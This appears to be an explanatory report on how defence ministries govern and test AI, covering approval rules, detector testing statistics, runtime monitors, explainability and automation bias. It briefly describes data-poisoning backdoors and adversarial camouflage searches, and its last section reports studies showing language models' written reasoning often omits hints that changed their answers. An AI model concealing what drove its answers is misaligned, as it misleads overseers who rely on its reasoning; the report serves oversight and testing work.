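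If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it.

The directive sets no pass marks or sample sizes for any of this. The official who owns the risk judges whether the evidence is adequate given how much people will rely on the system. The same numbers could hardly suit both a payroll assistant and a missile, but without fixed numbers, two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test report and both comply with the directive.

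### Who approves the risk

Every use of AI must have an overall ethical risk rating that combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. The rating determines who has to approve the use, and the UK Ministry of Defence arranges the levels as follows:

| Residual ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |
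| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |

Even a cheap detector that a small team built in a month may have to go to a minister, because a project's cost does not limit how far up it can be referred. The ministry also singles out AI that contributes to the use of force, and novel or contentious uses. When the risk in these cases is high enough for the ministry's top leadership to own, teams must refer them to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the ministry's AI policy.

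The directive bases the rating on residual risk (what remains after controls), rather than inherent risk (before any controls) or target risk (the level a team hopes to reach). It gives little explanation, but residual risk is what the approving official would be accepting, and the alternatives would clearly work worse. Almost any AI connected with weapons has a severe inherent risk, so a rating based on that would send ministers a large number of cases, many of them well controlled. A rating based on target risk would reward teams for promising to reduce risk.

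However, teams must carry out the risk assessment at the outset, when most of the controls exist only on paper, so residual risk is a forecast and hard to tell apart from a target. A team that assumes its analysts will reject 19 in 20 false marks may rate its detector's risk as moderate and keep the decision within the Army. If a trial later shows that they reject only 12 in 20, the case may belong two levels higher. The ministry requires a new assessment when material changes to a project alter its risk, but someone has to recognise the trial result as such a change.

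### When the assurance itself is too weak

The ministry also recognises "assurance risk", the risk that comes from the assurance process itself. It lists the likely causes as imprecise requirements, requirements that engineers can't trace through to the finished software, excessive complexity, and behaviour that is unpredictable or changes with experience. These problems create too much risk in some applications, where the directive says "AI must not be adopted".

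This is arguably the most demanding sentence in the document, because it can rule out a system that works. For example, a detector that retrains itself every night on the day's drone footage might be excellent, but nobody would have tested the version in use each morning. Under this rule, a lack of evidence that it fails would not be enough to justify using it.

The rule has no threshold, though, and Part 1 does not name an official who must apply it. It also appears alongside more permissive advice that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and that a team replacing people or older technology may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. A programme manager determined to proceed would probably try one of those arguments first.

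### Responsible AI officers and yearly statements

Each main organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that all its AI projects have suitable assurance. Project leaders must tell the officer about any medium- or high-risk system. When a system moves from developers to an operational unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risk. This handover matters because the people who know a detector's weaknesses best often do not move with it.

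Each organisation's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised the first round. By October 2025, 17 organisations had appointed an officer, including the Royal Navy and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The officers have a strategic role and don't test or certify systems, and most risks stay with local teams unless a project leader escalates them. An officer can therefore approve a sound process without knowing the detector's error rate.

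The report describes the UK Ministry of Defence's work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified, experienced staff as the biggest challenge across all the statements. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms and found that suppliers varied in ability. The ministry still concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. It is hard to be confident in that conclusion because the ministry was assessing itself and people qualified to judge were in short supply. The published summary does not give the number of systems that were delayed, changed or refused, which would have been better evidence than the number of appointments.

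### What the ministry has added since 2024

The directive provides for a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published a revised edition by early December, so the 2024 text presumably still applies. The ministry may have completed a review without changing the text, or revised it without publishing the new version.

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance across the ministry, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide for suppliers, the handbook maps the assurance process step by step, with the evidence each stage needs and the people to whom a team should escalate a problem. It seems to cover much of what the ministry had intended for Part 2. Its section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote the guide.

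The handbook has templates for model cards, but these are not enough alone, so it also calls for data cards and for system cards, which describe the whole system and its surroundings. Powell and Oswald had earlier proposed system cards for British intelligence. For the detector, the model card might report a miss rate on test images, while the system card would give the number of analysts on a night shift.

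The other addition is the AI Model Arena, a secure platform on which suppliers' models compete on the same military task. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it in November 2025 as a joint project with Advai, a British AI company, and a government investment fund for national security. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

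All four categories fall under the directive's reliability principle. The Arena has no separate category for explainability or bias, even though the centre says the evaluations draw on the directive. A model could rank first while falsely marking pickup trucks in one district, unless the performance score included a test for that error.

The UK Ministry of Defence's competition *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* shows how the Arena works. The ministry invited suppliers to enter object-detection models for a swarm of autonomous land-warfare drones. The first stage, from 16 September to 11 October 2026, compared the models on a common dataset. Suppliers who got through would then spend about two weeks improving their models with military users and "increasingly representative data", before a third stage in early 2027. That wording implies that the first dataset was less representative,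 so a high first-stage score is a reason to keep a supplier in the competition but weak evidence of how the swarm would perform in battle.

The centre was inconsistent about how much the Arena can prove. In its announcement, it placed the Arena before the more comprehensive testing that precedes deployment, but also predicted that the approach would "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". The first description is more believable. In a hypothetical example from Hogan Lovells, a defence organisation buys a tool to sort sensor data for analysts. A contractor later connects the tool's output to another system, and the tool ends up influencing where a drone goes. A test before purchase can't cover a use that nobody has thought of yet, so the directive's duties on monitoring and changes of use still matter.

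### NATO and Australia

Sharing AI with allies is also difficult. Before the UK uses a foreign model, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. When the UK exports or shares its own AI, the officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The Ministry of Defence hoped that a common NATO standard would help.

NATO has six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member country, is responsible for turning these into practical tools and a certification standard. The planned standard covers process, so a certificate would confirm that developers had followed suitable steps, without establishing that their detector finds nine tanks in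 ten. This would let allies recognise each other's certificates without exchanging secret test images. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with the standard, but it would be voluntary for member countries.

The board began work in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO (2023). The British directive still described the standard as in development in November 2024. The Foreign Office's October 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) said Britain was working with allies to advance NATO's approach to responsible AI, but did not mention certification. Nearly three years after the original deadline, NATO does not appear to have published the standard.

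Australia's requirements are lighter. *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), from the Australian Department of Defence, requires lawful use, adherence to five principles, and controls proportionate to the risk. It calls for "robust Test and Evaluation" and for reviews after incidents, but has no equivalent of Britain's three datasets, tests at the edge of the domain or increasing levels of approval. A team could therefore meet the Australian policy with rather thin evidence if its managers considered that proportionate.

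The Australian text requires that people be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs, whereas the British directive accepts that an individual decision may be impossible to explain. Read literally, the Australian rule would be hard for many modern neural networks to meet, so Australian officials probably mean something looser, such as good records.

Second, Australia requires one identifiable Accountable Officer to answer for a system at each stage of its life. Before handing the system over, that officer must document and accept its risks, limits and controls, and communicate them to the successor. An Australian investigating a bad strike should therefore be able to identify the officer accountable for the detector on that day. The British directive has a similar handover between senior officers, but they oversee whole organisations rather than individual systems.

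## How are safety and reliability tested?

An officer who takes responsibility for a detector needs to know how often it fails, in what conditions, and whether anyone will notice the failures. In May 2024 the Pentagon's AI office published four frameworks for testing this. They cover the AI model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). This order runs roughly from laboratory to field, although testers often work on several at once.

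Two Department of Defense documents describe the test procedures in more detail. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on developmental testing, in which contractors and government engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets requirements for operational testing, in which military test agencies judge whether a system works in realistic conditions. The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature, so it suits the satellite-image detector much better than a language model.

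### The model alone

Testers begin by running the trained model on stored images whose contents they already know. The two basic measures are recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector marks, and precision, the share of its marks that are real vehicles. Plain accuracy is almost useless here because if one image tile in 10,000 contains a vehicle, a detector that never marks anything is right 99.99% of the time.

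The Department of Defense manual separates the data much as the British directive does, but adds a set of test images that developers and government testers share so that both measure the model the same way. The independent test set, which the developers never see, must represent real operations and include some images unlike the training data. The CDAO's JATIC programme supplies shared software for testing models.

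A model that misses its targets goes back for more training, often with better data. This failure is easy to fix, provided the targets are right. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a sensor that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only detection, the developers will tune the sensor to avoid missing an attack, and false alarms may rise until troops can't use it. Testers should therefore find out what the contractor is trying to maximise. They also need access to the training images and the model, which standard contract terms on "data" and "software" may not cover.

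### How many trials are enough?

For the rare missile launcher, the chance of a perfect score on n independent images, or trials, is (1 − p)^n, where p is the detector's true miss rate. To rule out a miss rate of p with confidence C, testers require that chance to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

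At 95% confidence and a miss rate of 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the testers need 299 images and no misses. Other combinations give these numbers:

| Miss rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra images, but demonstrating a miss rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many. The 95% confidence level means that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% probability that the detector is good.

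A test with 299 images, the bare minimum, allows no misses. Testers need 473 images to allow one miss and 628 to allow two. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 images without a miss, so a team that collects exactly 299 will probably reject it. The team also has to set the number of images before testing. If it keeps adding images until the detector passes, a bad detector's chance of passing rises above one in 20.

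All of this assumes that the images are independent and typical of real use, and that the miss rate stays constant. Military data often violate all three assumptions.

Correlated images are the most common problem, because a drone can film 300 frames of launchers in a few seconds. For example, those frames might show ten launchers, thirty times each. A detector that finds a launcher in one frame will probably find it in the next. If it finds each launcher in either all thirty frames or none, the testers have ten independent trials, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates above 26%. When the correlation is weaker, statisticians divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per launcher and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent images, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates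 above about 14%.

Correlation can also make the independent test set too easy. The manual forbids any overlap between that set and the developers' images, but two frames filmed a second apart count as different images. A model trained on one will do well on the other.

The calculation also depends on terrain. If 284 of the 299 images show desert and 15 show snow, a perfect score supports the 1% claim only for that mix. The 15 snow images alone rule out only miss rates above 18%, which is little help to a commander operating in snow. To support the 1% claim separately for four kinds of terrain in three kinds of light, testers need 12 × 299 = 3,588 images, and each further factor multiplies that number. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, including the combinations of features that occur there. This helps testers find gaps in the data,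 but they still need to collect the images to fill them.

An enemy who adapts is a worse problem, because the formula treats misses as random. An enemy with a copy of the detector, or a similar model, can try camouflage patterns until one works and then paint it on every launcher. The miss rate then jumps from under 1% to whatever the pattern achieves, at the same moment for every unit that uses the software. Testing on more images of unpainted launchers would not have revealed this risk.

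### Searching for the worst case

Engineers test an aircraft at selected speeds and altitudes and estimate its performance in between. This works because performance usually changes smoothly, and physics explains the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. Engineers have no comparable theory of where a neural network will fail. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that standard test designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable learned systems are. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, usually with different methods.

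Engineers use "robustness" to mean either insensitivity to small changes in the input or acceptable performance in the worst case. To test the first, they blur, darken or rotate images and count how often an object detector's answer changes. They do not need new labels, because a tank in a rotated image is still a tank. But a detector that never marks anything would get a perfect score, so the test is only useful alongside a measure of correctness.

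Testers have to search for a model's worst errors. For example, a program starts with an image in which a detector finds a tank, makes a small change to the pixels, keeps the change if the detector's score falls, and repeats until the detector no longer finds the tank or the program reaches a set limit. Testers then measure the share of images for which the attack succeeds within that limit. This search can find failures that thousands of random changes would miss, but if it finds none, a better search still might. Mathematical techniques called formal methods can sometimes put a firm bound on a model's worst errors.

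An enemy can usually alter the physical scene more easily than the pixels inside a military network, so testers also need to use nets, decoys and paint. Automated search tools depend on a simulated environment that the Pentagon has accredited for the purpose. A pattern that works in simulation may still fail on a muddy vehicle, and one that fails in simulation may work in the field.

When testers find a weakness, developers can add training examples or accept slightly worse average performance in return for fewer extreme errors. If neither works, the programme may have to approve the detector for a narrower range of conditions.

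Live-fire testing traditionally means shooting at equipment to see whether it survives. For AI, the Department of Defense manual requires these tests to also include evasion (deceiving the model), data poisoning, and attempts to extract information from the model. Because ordinary test images are unlikely to trigger a backdoor planted by poisoning, testers have to check where the data came from and look for suspicious labels. They could also plant poisoned images in a copy of the training set and see whether the programme's own checks catch them. If the real training set has been poisoned, developers may have to discard it as well as the model, because retraining on the same images could restore the backdoor.

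### The model inside its system

The model then has to run on military hardware. A small drone has limited power, cooling and memory, so engineers may compress the model to fit, and the compressed version is not exactly the model that passed the earlier tests. Under the manual, testers should consider this effect. They also check how the model interacts with sensors and other software, using both live equipment and simulation. A failure at this stage may call for a different computer or a redesign of the surrounding software, even if the model itself is good.

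Other parts of the system rely on the detector's confidence scores, so testers check whether those scores match how often the detector is right. They collect the boxes with scores near 0.9 and count how many contain real vehicles. If 900 out of 1,000 do, the score is well calibrated at that level, and if only 600 do, the detector is overconfident. A common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the scores and the fraction of correct detections across all score ranges, weighted by the number of boxes in each.

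A detector that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay well calibrated in use. Where vehicles are rarer than in the test set, a box with the same score is less likely to contain a vehicle. The detector may also give a high score to a wrong detection when an object is unlike anything in its training data, so a high score is poor evidence that the detector is still inside its operational design domain.

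The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance, a design for models that do well on average but occasionally fail badly. A separate monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data and whether tiny changes to it would alter the output. If these checks suggest the model is unreliable, the monitor switches to a simpler, more dependable backup. Suppose the model fails on 1% of images, the monitor catches 90% of those failures, and the backup correctly handles 95% of the cases it receives. Those failures would then fall from 1% of images to about 0.15%.

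That is a big improvement, but testers still have to check that the monitor reacts in time, the switch works in both directions, and the backup is good enough at the job. For example, if the backup is a team of three analysts and it starts snowing at noon, the monitor may overwhelm them by sending every image at once.

### The system with its users

Even a well-built system can fail because of how people use it. The CDAO's framework for this stage covers 13 topics, including workload, usability and whether operators know the system's limits. Testers measure whether operators' trust is well calibrated, meaning they rely on the system when it performs well and hold back when it does not. The CDAO wants testers to evaluate training with representative troops rather than with engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews.

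The team's performance can differ surprisingly from that of its members. For example, the detector might miss 10% of vehicles and an analyst working alone 15%. If she searches every image as well as checking the detector's boxes, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1.5%. This is optimistic, because a well-hidden vehicle is hard for both of them to find. If she looks only at the boxes and wrongly rejects 5% of the real vehicles in them, the team misses 14.5%, which is worse than the detector alone. Her work may still be worthwhile because she removes false alarms, but evaluators could not have predicted either result by testing the detector and the analyst separately.

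Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, also found that human-AI teams in simulated searches for improvised bombs did not perform within the range that the expected limiting cases suggested. For some ways of dividing the work, enlarging the map while keeping the density of bombs the same caused large changes in relative performance. A simulation can't predict the size of such effects in the field, but this result is a good reason to repeat tests with users when the setting changes, even if the change looks harmless.

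After a failure here, the programme may redesign the display, retrain the operators or change how a unit uses the system. The guidebook warns that this may be necessary even when the model meets its own targets. It also says that good outcomes are not enough evidence, because a few test scenarios cover little of what might happen. Testers should also find out whether the people and the software reached their decisions for valid reasons.

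### Operational trials

Before an operational trial, a readiness review examines the earlier evidence. The reviewers are likely to ask whether small changes in test conditions caused large changes in performance, and whether the system showed emergent behaviour, which is unexpected behaviour arising from interactions between its parts. If any such behaviour was harmful or unexplained, the programme must describe how it will prevent that behaviour during the trial and stop it if it occurs. A safety official must also clear the system before service members take part.

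Military test agencies then judge the system's effectiveness (whether it helps a unit accomplish its mission) and its suitability (whether the unit can operate and maintain it in the field). The Department of Defense manual requires them to use the withheld test data. They must also evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

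The usual reliability measure for equipment, the average time between failures, does not work well for AI. Software does not wear out, and 500 uneventful hours over empty desert are almost no evidence of how well a system detects missile launchers. Field trials are also small. By the formula above, even 29 independent missions without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 10%. Agencies therefore combine field results with simulations and earlier tests, which is reasonable if the earlier conditions were similar.

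Officials use the trial results to decide whether to go ahead with full production. If the results are poor, they may delay the system, order repairs or restrict its use.

### Watching for drift

After deployment, a change in the images reaching the detector, known as data drift, can make its test results out of date. The manual requires test organisations to enable timely detection of drift and to support monitoring of the fielded system, for example with automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version.

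A simple drift monitor compares each day's images with the test set, using features such as brightness, resolution and the model's internal measurements, and raises an alarm if the difference is large. It can work quickly because nobody has to label the new images, but it measures changes in the images rather than a fall in performance. It might therefore raise an alarm over snow that doesn't affect the detector, or miss a new camouflage net that hides every launcher but barely changes the statistics of the whole image.

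Measuring directly how many vehicles a detector misses takes a lot of work. If one tile in 10,000 contains a vehicle and the detector misses 10% of them, a reviewer would have to look through about 100,000 unmarked tiles to find one miss. It would take much less work for a unit to fly the drone over its own vehicles, whose positions it knows, though these may not look like the enemy's.

Returning to an earlier version works well after a bad update, but it does not help the detector in winter, because the earlier version was not trained on snow either. In that case, the unit needs a fallback or has to stop using the detector until developers have retrained and retested it.

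### Weekly updates and a process built for hardware

Test results for a detector strictly apply only to the version tested, whereas results for a gun stay useful for years because the gun changes little. According to the Department of Defense manual, even training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. If developers updated the detector every week and testers started afresh each time, they would need 52 × 299 = 15,548 new images of launchers a year to support one claim about one kind of target.

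To check an updated model, testers can have a computer rerun stored images overnight, or compare the old and new versions on recent footage and examine only the disagreements. But developers who keep getting scores from the same hidden images will gradually tune the model to them, and a comparison will not reveal vehicles that both versions miss. Trials with troops are too slow and expensive to repeat every week, so someone has to decide which updates justify a new trial. The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for that decision in the plan for maintaining the system.

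The Pentagon's traditional test sequence allows little such repetition. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023), a white paper by a Pentagon test official, described contractor, developmental and operational tests that ran largely in series and did not explicitly account for AI that changes during development and use. It proposed continuous testing instead. The February 2025 guidebook adopts this idea, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also calls for iterative evaluation.

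Guidebooks are optional, however, and the binding policies have changed less. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared those policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (virtual copies of a product) and related digital records, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO also examined documents from eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that any had put the practices into effect.

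GAO studied weapons in general, but its findings apply fairly directly to AI. If the army buys the detector as separate software, policy requires a plan for iterative testing, but if a contractor builds it into a new armoured vehicle, the detector's tests will probably follow the vehicle's timetable. The Pentagon expected 79 of its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, compared with 10 years in a similar GAO count in 2019. The master schedules for such programmes also assume that each task happens once, but developers usually train several models before they get a satisfactory one.

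Slow reporting makes this worse. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, testers did not usually share their findings until the final report was signed. If a model changed weekly, its developers would learn about faults in a version they had already replaced. However, GAO regards bad test results as an early warning that a programme began with unrealistic plans, and it does not blame testing for most delays.

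GAO made 13 recommendations, including that policy require iterative testing and early involvement of testers. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon, the secretary ordered an overhaul of weapons buying that included more adaptable testing, simpler test requirements and less oversight of tests. GAO did not assess these changes. More adaptable testing would suit a detector that changes every week, but with less oversight, the programme that wants to release an update may also decide whether it needs a new trial.

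## What does explainability add, and can it be tested?

Tests can measure how often the detector marks empty ground, but they can't show why it marked a particular haystack. Several people might want to know why, for different purposes. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions users have about an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

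A developer wants to know what in the image led the detector to draw a box, so that she can find and fix the fault. She has days and can run the model thousands of times. An analyst has ten seconds to decide whether to accept the box. A commander has to account for a strike, perhaps with a lawyer's help. He needs to know how often the detector is wrong in the conditions of the strike and what else supported the identification. The model's internal calculations would probably add little.

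An investigator looking into a bad strike has to reconstruct it from the original image, the score, the threshold and the exact version of the model. If the developers update the model every week and delete the old versions, no explanation method will help her.

Explanations can also help the enemy, because anyone who knows why the detector misses some launchers could use that knowledge to hide others. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider security, privacy and intellectual property before they explain how a system works. If they have good reason not to explain it fully, they should find another way to help people understand it well enough.

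### How the main methods work and how they mislead

#### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch of the image with grey, run the detector again and record how far its score falls. The software repeats this across the whole image. If covering a tank's turret lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, the turret comes out red, and if covering some sand lowers it only to 0.89, the sand stays blue. Faster methods calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score.

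A developer can use heat maps to discover that a detector is relying on the wrong thing, such as a caption in the corner of every training image that contains a tank. But a heat map shows only which parts of an image affect the model's output. A red patch on the roof of a lorry could reflect the roof's shape, colour or shadow, and the analyst will tend to assume whichever seems most sensible.

Some heat maps mostly trace the outlines of objects, whatever the model has learned. Engineers can check for this by scrambling the model's learned values and drawing the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original isn't evidence of what the model learned.

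#### Shapley values

Covering one patch at a time fails when either of two clues is enough for the model. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.9 if it can see either a tank's turret or the tracks it left in the sand, and 0.1 if it can see neither. Covering only one of them leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still visible. Both clues therefore look irrelevant, although together they account for almost the whole score.

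Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the clues in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. If the turret comes first, it raises the score by 0.8, and if it comes second, it adds nothing, so its value is 0.4. The tracks also get 0.4, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For n features, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

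Here S is a set of features that leaves out i, v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present, and the sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. An image divided into 20 regions has 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

The weak point is v(S), because a model can't process an image with a hole in it. The software has to fill the hole, and what it uses affects the values. If an image with both clues greyed out scores 0.4 instead of 0.1, the turret's value falls from 0.4 to 0.25, although the detector is the same. The values also don't show whether a clue is reliable. A developer has to work out that a detector relying on tracks in sand may struggle on tarmac.

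#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a haystack marked by mistake, the software might find that the mark disappears if the shadow is a third shorter. This explanation is easy to understand and suggests a test, since the developer can collect images taken at noon, when shadows are shorter, and count the false marks.

There are usually many such changes, and the software presents only one or a few. If it shows a change to the shadows, the user may not learn that changing the colour of the hay would have worked just as well. The smallest change may be to scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person, or it may be one that could never happen in the real world.

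#### Similar examples

Software can also retrieve the training images that the model represents most similarly to the new one. If the five closest matches for a marked object all show tanks, the analyst may feel reassured, but if three show lorries under nets, she should look again. This method suits people who know vehicles better than statistics.

The search always returns five images, even when nothing in the training set closely resembles the new one, so the display also needs to show how close the matches are. The model may also group images by sand colour while the analyst assumes it groups them by vehicle. In defence, the analyst may not be cleared to see some of the nearest images.

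#### Stated uncertainty

The detector's confidence score may help the analyst decide which boxes to spend more time on, though it doesn't give a reason for the detection. Developers can also train several versions of the model and measure how much they disagree. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs that a single model would score too confidently. But if all the versions were trained on the same desert images, they may agree on the same wrong answer in snow.

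### Do explanations improve decisions?

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made the first large attempt to find out what explainability adds. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users "understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the research teams measured the effect of their explanations on users' understanding, trust and task performance.

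The user studies sensibly measured trust separately from performance, because greater trust is good only if the system deserves it. People generally liked having explanations, but performance gains were often modest and came mainly on harder tasks, such as searching cluttered scenes. No type of explanation was best for everyone.

It is hard to measure how well users understand an AI system. Researchers often ask users to predict what the system will do next and count the correct answers. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that this can produce misleading results, and tried a different measure, "Loss in Value", with 69 participants to see which of them the explanations worked well for. Sandia National Laboratories grades explainability itself using maturity levels, but a high grade is not evidence that an analyst will make fewer mistakes.

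Civilian experiments since then have had mixed results. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies in which people judged wild mushrooms with help from AI, a task where mistakes can be fatal. Visual explanations could help people trust the AI more appropriately and make more correct decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation for people working with software agents, and found that counterfactuals helped but confidence scores had shortcomings. On the other hand, AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that highlighting text with popular explanation methods made people more confident when matching scientific papers to reviewers.

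That kind of confidence can do harm. Suppose that, without heat maps, the analyst accepts 90 of 100 correct boxes and 10 of 100 false ones. Heat maps make all the boxes look a little more convincing, so with them she accepts 97 and 20. Her score on this balanced test falls only slightly, from 180 right answers out of 200 to 177. But in the field, where she may see 100 false boxes for every real vehicle, she now passes on about 20 false targets per real vehicle instead of 10.

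#### Over-reliance among soldiers and civilians

This is a form of automation bias, and its extent seems to depend on who the users are and whether they care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing something close to their real jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. This is encouraging for trained analysts, but it also means that online experiments with crowd workers are poor evidence of how analysts would behave, whether or not they find bias.

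Experiments with military users are rare. One of the few, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and could change the answer.

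Cadets changed their answers in 14% of the trials with advice, compared with 23% for 702 civilians of similar age and education who did the same exercise in 2022. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9% of trials. The cadets were less prone to this mistake. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but say they can't prove it.

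A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the civilians' switching was probably sensible.

The experiment tested the effect of describing an adviser as extensively tested, but it didn't include explanations of individual answers. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had that description, and whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser would be reasonable in real life, but the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the description didn't indicate whether a particular answer was right. If a sentence about testing can change cadets' decisions this much, an exaggerated claim in a supplier's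 model card could also change decisions.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the larger survey that the civilians came from, which covered 9,000 people in nine countries. Over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more. A one-hour introductory course could therefore make an operator more likely to over-rely on AI, at least for a while.

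Accuracy can also lead people to rely on a system too much. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst whose detector is almost always right gets little practice at catching its mistakes. Rejecting a correct output can be just as deadly. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct output from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

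Designs that make people check the output independently seem to work best, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded that explanations may directly affect decisions when people have enough time to review them. It also warned that users will struggle to keep an accurate picture of a system that keeps changing. An analyst who has spent a month learning what the heat maps mean may have to relearn them after an update.

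Automation bias causes errors of commission, such as accepting a false mark, and errors of omission, such as failing to notice a tank because no box appeared. Explanations also can't help with errors of omission, because the software attaches each heat map to a box, so a tank without a box has no heat map to prompt the analyst to look.

### Does written reasoning reflect what a language model did?

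Many language models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An intelligence officer who reads a model's summary of foreign news might assume these steps show how the model arrived at it. They look more like an explanation than a heat map does, but they are also model output and can leave out what determined the answer.

A model's reasoning is called faithful if it includes the factors that influenced its answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, for example that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that earlier research using this test found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

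Young extended the test to 12 models whose trained parameters are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate, so low rates are not inevitable. Training methods predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

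For an intelligence agency, the difference between a model's reasoning and its final answer may matter more. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. An officer who sees only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence, even when the reasoning reveals it. An agency that buys a model therefore needs access to the full reasoning, which suppliers don't always provide.

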